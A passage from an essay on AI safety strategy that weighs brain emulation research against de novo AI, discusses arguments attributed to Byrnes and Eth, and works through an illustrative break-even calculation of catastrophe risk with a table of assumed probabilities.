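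Byrnes calls this an overreaction. He thinks the weight given to the harm of speeding up AI should be "high but not infinite", and that past failures are a reason to examine each argument sceptically, not to reject it unread. He also doubts that governments could stop basic AI research everywhere, so he expects that someone will eventually have to make a powerful AI safe. The author has more hope of a long delay and more to lose from shortening it. The author would not cut a 30-year pause to 28 years for an extra 0.1% chance of solving the alignment problem within ten years, though these numbers are only illustrative.

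Eth had proposed a different way to favour one kind of research over another, which was to develop better probes. He thinks an emulation would need measurements from inside the synapses of a living brain, and that only probes a few billionths of a metre across could make them. Brain-copied AI could probably do without such detail, so better probes should help it less than they help emulation. Eth thinks their effect on the order of arrival matters most. Suppose brain-copied AI would arrive in 40 years and emulation in 43, and probes would bring them forward by four and eight years. Emulation would then arrive in 35 years, a year before brain-copied AI. If emulation had been ten years behind instead of three, brain-copied AI would still come first, and four years sooner than without the probes. His advice therefore depends on emulation being close behind brain-copied AI, and on de novo AI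 not arriving before both.

### A break-even calculation

Some of this disagreement is about probabilities, so it helps to put numbers in, even invented ones. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 0.1 if the research produces a full emulation, 0.5 if it produces only a partial one, and 0.4 if nobody does the research. Let $s$ be the probability of full success, and assume for now that every other project ends with a partial emulation. The research lowers the risk if

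$$0.1s + 0.5(1-s) < 0.4, \quad\text{so}\quad s > 0.25.$$

In general, if the three risks are $f$ after a full emulation, $b$ after a partial one and $n$ without the research, and $b$ is the largest, the research lowers the risk when

$$s > \frac{b-n}{b-f}.$$

The answer moves a long way when one number changes.

| Assumption | Full emulation | Partial emulation | No research | Success must be likelier than |
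|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 25% |
| Partial copies are more dangerous | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 50% |
| Power often corrupts emulations | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 50% |
| De novo AI has a clean design | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 75% |
| De novo AI is nearly as bad as a partial copy | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 5% |

The last two rows show why it matters what de novo AI is like. Someone who expects a clean design should support emulation research only if it has a very good chance of success, while someone alarmed by trained networks should support it even if the chance is small. If partial copies are safer than the AI that companies would otherwise build ($b$ is below $n$), the research lowers the risk even with no chance of full success, and the wiki's ranking of brain-copied AI below de novo AI is probably wrong.

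Some projects will produce nothing usable, which leaves the risk at 0.4. If this happens 80% of the time, then with the starting figures the research breaks even when full success has a probability of 5% and partial success 15%. A low chance of success is therefore not enough reason to reject a project. The result depends on how often it would succeed fully compared with how often it would produce only a useful part, and the essay predicts that the second will be far more common.

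Two other changes make the research look worse. Bostrom's second transition is one. If people who survive the arrival of emulations face a further risk of 0.2 when de novo AI arrives, the total risk after full success is

$$1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.28,$$

and the required chance of success rises from 25% to about 45%. The other is that a successful project also passes through partial copies, which somebody else could exploit before it finishes. If that happens half the time, and the risk is then 0.5, the average risk on the way to a full emulation is 0.3, and the project needs a 50% chance of success. If it happens three-quarters of the time, the average is 0.4, so even a project that was certain to succeed would be no better than doing nothing.

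In these terms, Byrnes claims that $b$ differs from one project to another. A partial map of the cortex's learning method might have a $b$ of 0.5 or more, while a partial map of human drives might have a $b$ of 0.38. That is below the 0.4 risk without the map, so mapping human drives would be worthwhile even if no one ever emulated a person. The essay's reply would be that people who estimate 0.38 for their own project have often been too hopeful. If the true figure were 0.42, the map would raise the risk by as much as Byrnes hoped to lower it, and neither side can measure the difference.
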